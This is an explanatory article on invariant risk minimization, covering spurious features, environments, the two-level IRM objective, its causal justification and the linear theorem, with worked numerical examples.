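# Invariant risk minimization and the IRMv1 gradient penalty

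## Learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning method for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources absent from the training data. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Ordinary training uses any pattern that lowers the error, whereas IRM looks for features of the input for which the same prediction rule is best in every source. The ideal form is hard to solve, so in practice people use a simpler objective, IRMv1, which adds a gradient penalty to the usual training error.

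### Cows, camels and backgrounds

The usual example is a set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network trained on the pooled photographs to tell the animals apart has a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. It has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

Arjovsky and colleagues' thought experiment is based on *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. A classifier trained on images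 from ten locations mislabeled 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20% but did not eliminate the gap.

Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 questions about images in which something, often the background or an accompanying object, suggests a wrong answer. No model scored above 38%, while random guessing would give 41%. The questions came from mistakes made by GPT-4o, one of the models tested, so the scores show that such errors exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes background errors in CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used image encoders, and warns of medical systems that tie a disease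 to a particular scanner.

Pooling the pictures discards information about which features vary between environments. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand in pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Grass goes with cows to a different degree in each country, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both. Keeping the two sets apart reveals this difference, but standard practice is to shuffle them together. Bottou (2020) objected to this in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*: "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" The makers of MNIST, the well-known collection of handwritten digits, for example, mixed data gathered from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

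### Environments, risk and prediction

An environment, written e, is one source of data, such as a country, a hospital or a camera. It has its own joint distribution of the input X and the target Y, which is the quantity to predict. A predictor f turns an input into a guess, and a loss function ℓ scores the guess against the truth, for instance by the squared difference. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

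R^e(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e) ]

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary training method of choosing the predictor with the lowest total loss over all the training data, regardless of which environment the data come from. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the target changes between environments, such as the grass in the pictures of cows.

The training environments belong to a larger family, which contains every environment one cares about, seen or unseen. The out-of-distribution risk of a predictor is its worst risk anywhere in that family:

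R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all environments e in the family

This is a demanding measure, and Arjovsky (2019) adopts it with reservations in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in all the others. Averaging over environments would avoid that, but it requires a probability for each environment that might occur, and people can seldom specify one. With either measure, learning anything about unseen environments requires some assumption that links them to the seen ones.

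IRM also splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w∘Φ. w is called a classifier even when the task is to predict a number. For the animal pictures, a good Φ would keep the animal's shape and drop the landscape, and w would assign the label.

Under squared loss, the best classifier on given features is a conditional expectation. The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over the cases in which X equals x. For example, roll a fair die, let X record whether the number is even or odd, and let Y be 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise. Of the three even numbers, only 2 is prime, so E[Y | X = even] is 1/3. Of the three odd numbers, 3 and 5 are prime, so E[Y | X = odd] is 2/3.

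To see why these averages are the best guesses, start with a single guess m for a random Y. Its expected squared error splits into two terms:

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)²

Only the last term depends on m, and it is zero when m = E[Y]. When an input X is available, the same argument applies to each group of cases that share a value x, so the best guess for the group is E[Y | X = x]. As Shalizi (2024) points out in *Regression*, this holds whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. The cross-entropy loss common in classification leads to the same answer, with the probability of the label in place of the average.

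### Three variables and two environments

Arjovsky concedes in the thesis that, with unlimited data, ERM would learn to use shape in the cow example, because shape identifies a cow every time and grass only about nine times in ten. The network relies on the background only because data are limited and it has more parameters than examples. The 2019 paper therefore uses a small artificial problem in which the spurious feature is the better predictor in training, however much data one collects.

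The problem takes the form of a structural equation model, a list of assignments with one line for each variable. Each line computes its variable from the variables that directly cause it, plus independent random noise. Running the list from top to bottom, like a computer program, produces one example. An intervention replaces one or more lines and leaves the others as they were. An ordinary statistical model lacks this second use: as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains, it covers only data drawn under unchanged conditions, while a structural model also gives the distribution after an intervention. The model here has three lines:

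X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance s

Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s

X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The full family of environments is far larger, allowing any replacement of the equations for X1 and X2 and any noise variance for Y up to a fixed limit.

The task is to predict Y by a rule of the form a1·X1 + a2·X2 with the least mean squared error. All the training variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so the conditional expectation has exactly this form. From X1 alone, the best coefficient is E[X1·Y] / E[X1²] = s/s = 1. From X2 alone it is E[X2·Y] / E[X2²] = 2s/(2s + 1). With both inputs, setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

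s = a1·s + a2·s

2s = a1·s + a2·(2s + 1)

The coefficients sum to 1 by the upper equation. Substituting that into the lower equation gives a2 = s/(s + 1) and a1 = 1/(s + 1).

| Inputs used | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Mean squared error, s = 10 | Mean squared error, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

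(The errors in the last two rows equal the coefficients on X2 because the noise in X2 has variance 1.)

The regression on X1 alone is the only one in the table whose coefficient stays the same when s changes, but its training error is ten to twenty times that of the alternatives. X2 is a copy of Y with a little noise, so any method that selects for accuracy will use it. Stability alone doesn't make a rule good, since always guessing 0 is just as stable and has errors of 20 and 40.

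Replacing the line for X2 with X2 ← 1,000,000 does not change Y, because X2 appears nowhere in the line that computes Y. With s = 10, Y almost always lies between −15 and 15, and the rule that uses X1 still has a mean squared error of 10. The rule fitted to X2 in that environment now predicts about 952,000, and the rule fitted to both inputs predicts about 909,000. These errors grow without bound as X2 is set to larger values, so any rule with some weight on X2 has infinite out-of-distribution risk. A rule that drops X2 but multiplies X1 by anything other than 1 also has infinite risk, because an intervention can make X1 arbitrarily large. Only the prediction Y = X1 keeps a finite risk across the family.

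The choice of family matters here because the two-input rule would still work under interventions on X1 alone. Its coefficients sum to 1, and any shift in X1 shifts X2 by the same amount.

### Why pooling and worst-case training keep X2

For any coefficients a1 and a2, the risk in an environment with variance s works out as

R(a1, a2) = s·[(1 − a1 − a2)² + (1 − a2)²] + a2²

This is a straight line in s, so pooling equal amounts of data from s = 10 and s = 20 is the same as training on one environment with s = 15. ERM then gives coefficients of 0.0625 on X1 and 0.9375 on X2. More data from the same two environments would only make these estimates more precise.

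A natural remedy is robust optimization, which minimizes the worst training risk instead of the sum. Its objective is the maximum over the training environments of R^e(f) − r_e, where the baseline r_e can adjust for noisy environments. This falls short as a way to minimize the out-of-distribution risk because the method is still closely tied to minimizing a weighted sum of training risks. Proposition 2 of the 2019 paper shows that, under standard regularity conditions, there are weights λ_e ≥ 0 such that the robust solution is a stationary point of Σ λ_e R^e(f).

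The proof rewrites the problem as minimizing a number M subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment. At the solution, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions give a nonnegative multiplier λ_e for each constraint, and the gradient of Σ λ_e R^e(f) with respect to f is zero. The baselines r_e are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and affect only the values of the weights λ_e. Robust training thus amounts to ERM on a dataset that mixes the environments in proportions determined by the worst case.

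In the three-variable problem, every such mixture behaves like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X2 is at least 0.909. If all baselines are zero, the noisier environment is the worst case and gets all the weight. The solution is then the regression for s = 20, where the coefficient on X2 is 0.952, higher than with plain pooling. Using the variance of Y as the baseline, another choice in the literature, shifts all the weight to s = 10 and gives a coefficient of 0.909.

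Bottou describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Robust training bounds the error on any mixture of the training distributions, but an environment in which X2 equals a million is not such a mixture. The coefficient of X2 changes between the training environments, which hints that X2 is unreliable, but neither objective uses this information.

Domain adaptation methods compare environments by looking for features with the same distribution in each one, which is the wrong criterion for this problem. The variance of X1 doubles from one training environment to the other, so matching distributions would penalize X1, the only input worth keeping.

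### What the proposers wanted

The setting of several environments came from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observed that a prediction based on all the direct causes of a target keeps working when someone intervenes on variables other than the target, while a prediction based on anything else may fail badly. Their method tests, for each subset of the measured variables, whether the relation between the subset and the target is the same in every environment, and keeps the variables that all the accepted subsets share. The method works without knowledge of which variables the interventions affected.

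Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to apply this idea to the kind of data people use to train neural networks, but they saw several obstacles. The search relies on the measured variables being meaningful causes and effects, which is a problem when the inputs are pixels. The version they built on is linear, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The three-variable problem doesn't meet that requirement, because the errors of the correct rule have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

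Bottou, then at Facebook's AI research unit and New York University, presented the project in a keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2019. The summary of that talk, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance* (2019), describes the aim as learning what is common to several datasets that show the same concept with different biases. The four researchers proposed learning the representation itself, which could be nonlinear, instead of searching through subsets of given variables. They also proposed requiring that the best classifier on top of the representation be the same in all training environments.

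## The invariant predictor and the two-level objective

Take a representation Φ and fit the best classifier on top of it separately in each environment. If a single classifier w is among the best in every environment, then in the terms of Arjovsky and colleagues Φ elicits an invariant predictor, w∘Φ. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write the condition as a set of inequalities, one for each environment e and each rival classifier w′:

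R^e(w∘Φ) ≤ R^e(w′∘Φ)

The usual shorthand is w ∈ argmin R^e(w′∘Φ), where argmin is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk. For now, w and w′ can be any functions.

In the three-variable problem, Φ = X1 satisfies the invariance condition because the best coefficient on X1 alone is the same in both environments. Φ = X2 fails because the best coefficient on X2 alone differs between them. The condition requires a predictor to be optimal only among those that use the same features, so an invariant predictor can be far less accurate than one that uses the whole input.

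### Equal conditional averages

The definition concerns risks, but the motivation for it was a stable relation between features and target. For squared and logistic loss these amount to the same thing. Φ elicits an invariant predictor exactly when, for every pair of environments e and e′,

E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h]

at every feature value h that occurs in both. (The set of values that occur in an environment is the support of Φ there.) The 2019 paper states this without proof, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, supply a short one.

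Since w can be any function, we can minimize the risk by choosing the best w(h) separately for each feature value h. Under squared loss, the best w(h) in an environment is the average of Y given h in that environment. If one w is optimal in both environments, w(h) equals both averages at every shared h, so the averages agree. Conversely, if the averages agree at every shared h, we can set w(h) to the average in any environment where h occurs. The choice of environment doesn't change the value, so this gives a single w that is optimal in both environments.

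For logistic loss, code the two labels as −1 and 1, and let p be the probability of label 1 given h. A classifier value ω has expected loss

p·log(1 + e^(−ω)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^ω)

and setting the derivative to zero gives ω = log(p/(1 − p)). The average label is m = 2p − 1, so this is the same as ω = log((1 + m)/(1 − m)). Different averages give different values of ω, and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

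When Y has only two labels, its average given h determines its whole distribution given h. Arjovsky notes that for any discrete target one can require the full conditional distributions to match. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, states the condition for cross-entropy as independence of the target and the environment given Φ(X). Squared loss requires only that the averages agree, so the noise around them can vary. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, call equal conditional averages the minimal requirement in invariant learning, because some other methods assume that the whole conditional distribution is stable.

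The condition is easy to check by hand in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit environments. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input X1 is Y with its sign flipped 25% of the time in every environment. The input X2 is Y with its sign flipped 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.

| Representation | Average of Y, first environment | Average of Y, second environment | Invariant? |
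|---|---|---|---|
| X1, when it is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| X2, when it is 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| X1 and X2, when both are 1 | 0.929 | 0.846 | No |
| The product X1·X2, when it is 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Two representations are equivalent here if they group the four possible inputs in the same way. Of the 15 possible groupings, only the three marked "Yes" are invariant.

### The constrained problem

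Invariance alone does not make a predictor accurate, so IRM looks for the most accurate invariant predictor. The exact problem is:

minimize Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments

subject to w ∈ argmin R^e(w′∘Φ) for every training environment e

The lower level is the constraint that, given Φ, w must be an optimal classifier in each environment separately. The upper level minimizes total risk over the pairs (Φ, w) that satisfy this constraint. Without the constraint, the problem would be ERM.

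In the two-bit problem, the three invariant representations give only two predictors, because the constant and the product both lead to a prediction of 0, while X1 leads to 0.5·X1. Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error as the loss, which is 0.5 for the zero predictor and 0.375 for 0.5·X1, so the exact IRM solution is 0.5·X1. ERM uses both bits and reaches a lower training loss of about 0.22, but its predictor violates the invariance constraint.

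In this example, one can list all 15 groupings. No such list exists for images, and each candidate Φ requires a separate optimization in every environment. If w is a neural network, each optimization is itself a training run. One must then check whether some classifier is among the best in every environment, and repeat the whole process after any change to Φ.

Small changes to the feature can also break the constraint. In the three-variable problem, replacing X1 with X1 + 0.1·X2 makes the best multiplier 0.9828 in one environment and 0.9832 in the other, so the new feature fails the constraint, although X1 itself passes. A method that improves Φ in small steps would leave the permitted set almost immediately. Lopez-Paz, one of the original proposers, still describes the two-level problem as non-convex and computationally hard.

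He also calls it "doubly underspecified", because training covers only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. Kamath and colleagues point out that random variation in a sample will almost certainly make the conditional averages differ slightly, which probably leaves no invariant predictor. They suggest letting the risk of w exceed the minimum by up to a small ε in each environment, but leave open how to do this in practice.

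Photographs cause the opposite problem, because no two training images are identical. If Φ keeps the whole image, no feature value occurs in two environments, so there are no averages to compare. A classifier that memorizes every label then satisfies the constraint with zero training error.

### Constant features and separate supports

A constant representation maps every input to the same value, so w can only predict one number. It is invariant whenever the average of Y is the same in all environments. If half the animals are cows in one country and 90% are cows in another, the constant representation is not invariant. Tang and Liu, who propose a numerical score for invariance, use Φ(X) = 0 to show that a useless predictor can get a perfect score. The upper level of IRM addresses this case because, under squared loss, any invariant representation with which the average of Y varies has a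 lower risk than the constant.

When the supports do not overlap, the upper-level objective can favor a predictor that depends on the environment. Suppose every example in the three-variable problem also includes an environment identifier, and Φ keeps it along with X1 and X2. No feature value occurs in both environments, so the condition on averages holds vacuously. The classifier can use the identifier to apply the best rule on X1 and X2 for each environment. No predictor can do better on the training environments, so exact IRM would select this one over the predictor that uses only X1. In a new environment with a new identifier, the problem does not determine what w should predict.

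Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to look for features whose supports match across environments, and the other is to assume that w has a simple form, such as a linear function. Suppose a feature lies between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 2 and 3 in the other, and the target equals the feature in the first and twice the feature in the second. An unrestricted w can fit both rules, but a single multiplier cannot be both 1 and 2, so restricting w to be linear reveals that the relationship between the feature and the target changes.

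*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes classification problems in which a classifier that relies on spurious features is the best possible in every training environment. The paper shows that such a classifier solves both ERM and IRM but fails once the spurious features take values that the training data did not cover.

### Several invariant predictors

Sometimes more than one useful predictor is invariant, even across every environment one cares about. The predictor with the least training risk can then be the wrong choice. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. The average of Y given X1 is always 0.3·X1, and the average given X2 is always 0.3·X2, but no invariant predictor uses both. A number θ between −1/6 and 1/3 sets how often X2 is 0, with probability 1/3 + 2θ. The losses, again half the squared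 error, are:

loss of 0.3·X1 = 0.47

loss of 0.3·X2 = 0.47 + 0.09·θ

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X2 is rarely 0 and has a lower loss than X1, so IRM selects X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always 0 and carries almost no information about Y. Its loss rises toward 0.5, while the loss for X1 stays at 0.47.

A bound in Arjovsky's thesis gives conditions that would rule this out. Suppose the loss never exceeds C, and the distribution of Y given Φ(X) = h differs by at most δ between any two environments, measured in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). If the expected training loss is also at most r at every feature value h, then the risk in any environment of the family is at most r + C·δ. The bound r must hold at every h because a new environment may consist mostly of the feature values at which Y is hardest to predict. In Kamath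 and colleagues' example, X2 = 0 is such a value, and the average training loss is low even though the loss there is high.

### Missing minimizers and restricted classifiers

The definition assumes a best classifier exists, which isn't always true for logistic loss. Suppose a feature value h occurs only with cows, and cows have label 1. The loss at h is log(1 + e^(−ω)), which is about 0.00005 at ω = 10 and keeps shrinking as ω grows but never reaches a minimum. Read literally, the definition would therefore exclude a feature that identifies cows perfectly in every environment.

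Kamath and colleagues fix this by calling Φ invariant if, for every ε > 0, there is a single w whose risk is within ε of the infimum in every environment. A large enough ω meets any given tolerance. This differs from the relaxation for finite samples, which fixes one ε and accepts small violations. A similar gap can arise with squared loss if the permitted classifiers come arbitrarily close to the conditional average without including it. Adding the missing limits to the class fixes this.

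Which predictors count as invariant also depends on the functions allowed for w and Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments. If w can be any function, Φ = X elicits the predictor X², which makes no errors. If the whole predictor must be a multiple of X, the best coefficient is E[X·Y]/E[X²] = E[X³]/E[X²], which is 0 in every environment because positive and negative values of X³ cancel. The only linear invariant predictor is therefore zero, even though X determines Y.

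Restricting w can also allow predictors that the full definition would reject. If Φ(X) = 0 and w is linear, the prediction is 0 for every w, so all classifiers tie and the predictor passes. It passes even if Y averages 5 in every environment, where an unrestricted w could predict 5 and do better. Restricting w reduces the number of candidate predictors, but it also reduces the number of classifiers each one has to match or beat. If Φ is flexible enough to make up for the lost candidates, more predictors pass. This matters for the practical method, which restricts w to multiplication by a single number.

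### How invariance differs from other kinds of matching

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how domain adaptation can go wrong when it matches feature distributions across environments. In its example, inputs in one environment are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. In the other, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A predictor that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is correct in both environments.

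Adding 1 to the inputs in the first environment and subtracting 1 in the second gives features with identical distributions, spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every feature value has opposite labels in the two environments. Any classifier that uses these features therefore has error rates in the two environments that sum to 1. The features fail IRM's condition because the average label at each feature value is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other.

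Matching feature distributions also causes errors when label frequencies differ between datasets. If cows make up half of one dataset and 90% of another, a classifier on matched features predicts "cow" equally often in both. If it is perfect on the first, it is wrong at least 40% of the time on the second. (The 2019 paper gives a maximum accuracy of 20% for this case, but the stated proportions allow up to 60%.) *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which better feature alignment raises a lower bound on the combined error when label frequencies differ.

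A refinement is to match the feature distributions within each label, so that cows have the same feature distribution in every environment, and so do camels. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at two hospitals, so its results have the same distribution within each label at both. If half the patients are sick at one hospital and 10% at the other, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness at the first but only 50% at the second, so the test result is not invariant in IRM's sense.

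Conversely, IRM can keep features that matching within labels would discard. If different breeds of cow dominate in two countries, the features of cows are distributed differently in each, but either breed's features still identify a cow with certainty. When label frequencies are equal across environments, matching within labels is the stricter condition, by Bayes' rule. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle solve their colored-digit task as well as IRM, because the digit shapes and label frequencies in that task do not change.

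Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, requires the residuals, the differences between the target and its prediction, to have the same distribution in every environment. This requirement is too strict for the three-variable problem, and it does not guarantee invariance if each environment has its own regression. Suppose Y is X1 plus standard Gaussian noise in one environment and 2·X1 plus standard Gaussian noise in the other. The two regressions have identical residual distributions, but their coefficients are 1 and 2. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring the coefficients to be equal.

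## Why a stable prediction rule should be a causal one

Exact IRM selects a predictor that is stable across the training environments, but the out-of-distribution risk also covers environments that nobody has observed. Arjovsky and colleagues use causation to connect the two. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every environment comes from an intervention on one causal model, and no intervention changes the average of Y given its direct causes.
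2. A predictor that is invariant across all such environments uses only the direct causes of Y, and no other predictor has a lower out-of-distribution risk.
3. A predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all the others too.

If these hold, a few datasets can be enough to find the causal rule for Y without knowing the causal graph.

### Valid interventions

An intervention can replace any line of the structural equation model, including the one that computes Y from its direct causes, but Arjovsky and colleagues call it valid only if it meets three conditions:

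- The causal graph still has no cycles.
- The average of Y given its direct causes is the same as before.
- The variance of Y given its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The interventions allowed in the three-variable problem meet these conditions. Changing the equation for Y to 2·X1 plus noise would violate them, because it would double the average of Y given X1. Peters and colleagues required the equation for Y to stay exactly the same. The 2019 paper lets the noise level vary because real datasets differ in this way and because the noise level does not affect the best prediction under squared loss.

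One objection is that causation makes little sense for images, since no pixel causes another. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that causal relations hold between the objects in front of the camera, and that stable correlations in the image are a proxy for them. They also put invariance ahead of the causal graph, because a law such as PV = nRT for gases holds across experiments even though it is hard to say which quantity causes which.

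Choosing the environments is a more practical difficulty. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which relations are stable. Splitting the data by another variable, such as the label, can destroy the stable relation. If all the cows go into one environment and all the camels into the other, the average label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, whatever the feature. Lopez-Paz cites Russo, who studied invariance in the social sciences, as saying that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and considers this a central obstacle to generalizing beyond the training distribution.

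The direct causes must also be measured accurately. Suppose that in the three-variable problem we observe X1 with measurement noise of variance 1. The best coefficient on the measured value is then s/(s + 1), which is 0.909 in one training environment and 0.952 in the other. Because this coefficient changes between environments, the measured value violates the invariance condition even though X1 itself satisfies it.

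### Is the label a cause or an effect?

The stability of the relation between an input X and its label Y may depend on which causes the other. Bernhard Schölkopf has argued that the distribution of Y given X is often the same across environments when X causes Y, and often varies when X is an effect of Y. By his account, recognizing handwritten digits is an anticausal problem, meaning that the input is an effect of the label, because the writer first has a digit in mind and the pixels are the result.

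The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric disagrees with Schölkopf and says that most supervised learning is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the image. Several annotators often label the same image so that the result is nearly deterministic. If annotators label the same way in every environment, the average label given the whole image does not change between environments. The whole image is then an invariant representation, so with unlimited data exact IRM and ERM have the same solution. Irma concludes that this explains why ERM works so well in ordinary supervised learning.

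IRM therefore has a smaller role than the cow example suggests, though the students mention several cases in which ERM could still fail. The environments may contain different kinds of images, the model may be too simple, or there may be too few examples. They illustrate the last case with a linear problem that has n examples and 2n inputs, half of them causes of Y and half effects. Predicting Y from its causes requires coefficients of about a million, while predicting it from its effects requires coefficients of about a millionth. Many rules fit the training data perfectly, and standard training methods select one with small coefficients, which relies on the effects.

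Measurement noise in causal features can lead ERM to put weight on non-causal ones. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyzes linear models in which some features cause the label and others only share a common cause with those features. With exact measurements, the fitted model gives the non-causal features zero weight on average. When the causal features are measured with noise, it gives the non-causal features some weight because they help recover the lost information.

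Some labels are obtained without looking at the input. For example, an X-ray image might be labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The tumor affects both the image and the biopsy result. Irma expects invariance to be more useful in problems like this one.

Anticausal problems also show that an invariant feature need not be a cause. In the two-bit environments, Y is generated first and both input bits are noisy copies of it, so neither bit causes Y. X1 is still invariant, because its error rate and the frequency of each label are the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues note that generating the digit (X1) first and randomly flipping it to get the label produces exactly the same data, so one cannot tell from the training data whether X1 is a cause or an effect. The difference would matter only after an intervention on X1, which would leave the relation between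 X1 and Y intact if X1 is a cause but could break it if X1 is an effect.

### Why only the direct causes remain

Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that, across all valid interventions, three properties of a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant, it has the best possible out-of-distribution risk, and it predicts the average of Y given Y's direct causes. In the three-variable problem, for example, only the causal rule Y = X1 has a finite out-of-distribution risk. The rule that always predicts 0 is invariant across the two training environments but not across all valid interventions, because setting X1 to 5 moves the average of Y to 5.

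In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) works out which sets of variables are invariant when the line for Y never changes. Under two conditions on the environments, these are exactly the sets that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its descendants (the variables that Y affects, directly or through others). The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set but usually not the only one. This is consistent with the 2019 claim about predictors, because once the direct causes are known, other non-descendants add no information about Y, and the best predictor is the same function with or without them.

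Patel's two conditions exclude different kinds of mistakes:

- For every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set must differ between some pair of environments.
- The same must be true for every set that leaves out a direct cause.

The second condition can fail even when the environments intervene on every cause. For example, if Y levels off at high values of one cause, an environment that sets this cause high enough can hide the influence of the others.

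Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the step from invariance to the best out-of-distribution risk in a more general setting. They divide the input into two parts, X1 and X2, and let the family contain every joint distribution in which Y has one fixed distribution given X1. The relation can be nonlinear, and X1 does not have to be a cause of Y. They also use a stricter form of invariance, in which the whole distribution of Y given the features must match. Their theorem for squared loss covers continuous representations and classifiers and has four conditions:

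- The representations that are invariant across the training environments are also invariant across the whole family.
- The values of X1 in the training environments together cover the whole space of possible values.
- The feature space has at least as many dimensions as X1.
- The probability density of Y given X1 is continuous.

Under these conditions, every solution of the two-level problem has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk.

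The first step of the proof is to show that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the average of Y given X1. For any environment, the family also includes a version in which X2 is random and unrelated to X1 and Y. X2 doesn't help predict Y in this version, so any other predictor's risk there is at least as high as the risk of the average given X1 in the original environment.

The second step is to show that an invariant representation cannot depend on X2. Suppose Φ gives different features for X2 = a and X2 = b at some fixed value of X1. We can construct one environment in which X2 is a whenever Y is in a certain range and b otherwise, and a second with a and b swapped. Given the feature for a, Y is certainly in the range in the first environment and certainly outside it in the second, so Φ is not invariant. Only functions of X1 remain, and the one with the least training risk is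 the average of Y given X1.

For cross-entropy loss, Toyota and Fukumizu replace the condition on the density with a requirement that at least two labels be possible at every value of X1. This excludes the idealized cow example, in which the animal's shape determines the label with certainty. The requirement is also demanding for images because it must hold at every value of X1. The theorem concerns exact solutions of the two-level problem, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave practical methods such as IRMv1 to future work.

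### When training favors the wrong invariant predictor

Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors, 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2, that seems to contradict the claim that invariance leads to the best worst-case risk. In this example, a parameter θ sets how often X2 is 0. IRM selects 0.3·X2 if θ is negative in training, but as θ approaches 1/3, this predictor becomes hardly better than always predicting 0.

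More training environments with negative θ would not help. Kamath and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that almost any two distinct environments already determine which predictors are invariant across the family, and that each of these predictors uses at most one of the two inputs. Their proof uses a computer check of all 511 nonempty subsets of the nine possible input pairs. The average of Y does not depend on θ in 37 of these subsets, and it is nonzero in only six of those. The third premise therefore holds in this example, and IRM still chooses the wrong predictor.

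This happens because the family is much smaller than the set of all valid interventions. We can treat X1 as the cause of Y and X2 as an effect, since the average of Y given X1 never changes. A valid intervention could then set X2 to any value regardless of Y, and 0.3·X2 would no longer be invariant. We could equally treat X2 as the cause, and an intervention on X1 would then rule out 0.3·X1. The example contains neither kind of intervention, so both predictors remain invariant. Toyota and Fukumizu similarly reply that Kamath and colleagues built these distributions to make IRM fail.

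The example still matters in practice, because the environments people care about, such as a group of hospitals, rarely include every conceivable intervention. Kamath and colleagues consider requiring the joint distribution of Y and the features to be the same in every environment. This would select X1 in the example, but no predictor can meet the requirement when label frequencies differ between environments. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the whole family of environments.

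### How many environments the linear theorem needs

The remaining step is from the training environments to all the others. Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper proves it for linear models of the form

Y = Z1·γ + ε

X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 is a group of hidden variables with a stable relation to Y, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z1. Z2 is a second group that can depend on Z1 and ε in any way, and differently in each environment. The matrix S mixes the two groups into the d observed inputs, X. There must be a matrix S̃ such that S̃X = Z1. The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent features.

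The theorem requires the training environments to lie in "linear general position" of degree r. There must be more than d − r + d/r of them. For every nonzero vector x, we also compute one vector per environment,

E[X Xᵀ]·x − E[X·ε]

and these vectors must span a space of more than d − r dimensions. If the training environments satisfy this, any Φ with a classifier w that is optimal in all of them gives the predictor Z1·γ, which is invariant everywhere.

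The proof is by contradiction. Under squared loss, w is optimal on Φ in an environment exactly when

Φ·E[X Xᵀ]·Φᵀw = Φ·E[X·Y]

Substituting (S̃X)ᵀγ + ε for Y and moving everything to one side gives Φ·q = 0, where

q = E[X Xᵀ]·(Φᵀw − S̃ᵀγ) − E[X·ε]

Φᵀw, the coefficients of the whole predictor, must equal S̃ᵀγ, the coefficients of the correct one. If they differed, the bracket would be a nonzero vector, so by general position the vectors q from the different environments would span more than d − r dimensions. But Φ maps all of them to zero, and the vectors that a d × d matrix of rank r maps to zero span only d − r dimensions.

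The theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of interventions, but it can require many environments. With 20 inputs, it requires more than 12 environments for a representation of rank 10 and more than 39 for one of rank 1. Theorem 10 of the same paper shows that, with this many environments, the span condition fails only for a measure-zero set of matrices E[X Xᵀ]. Environments that differ in just one respect can still belong to this set.

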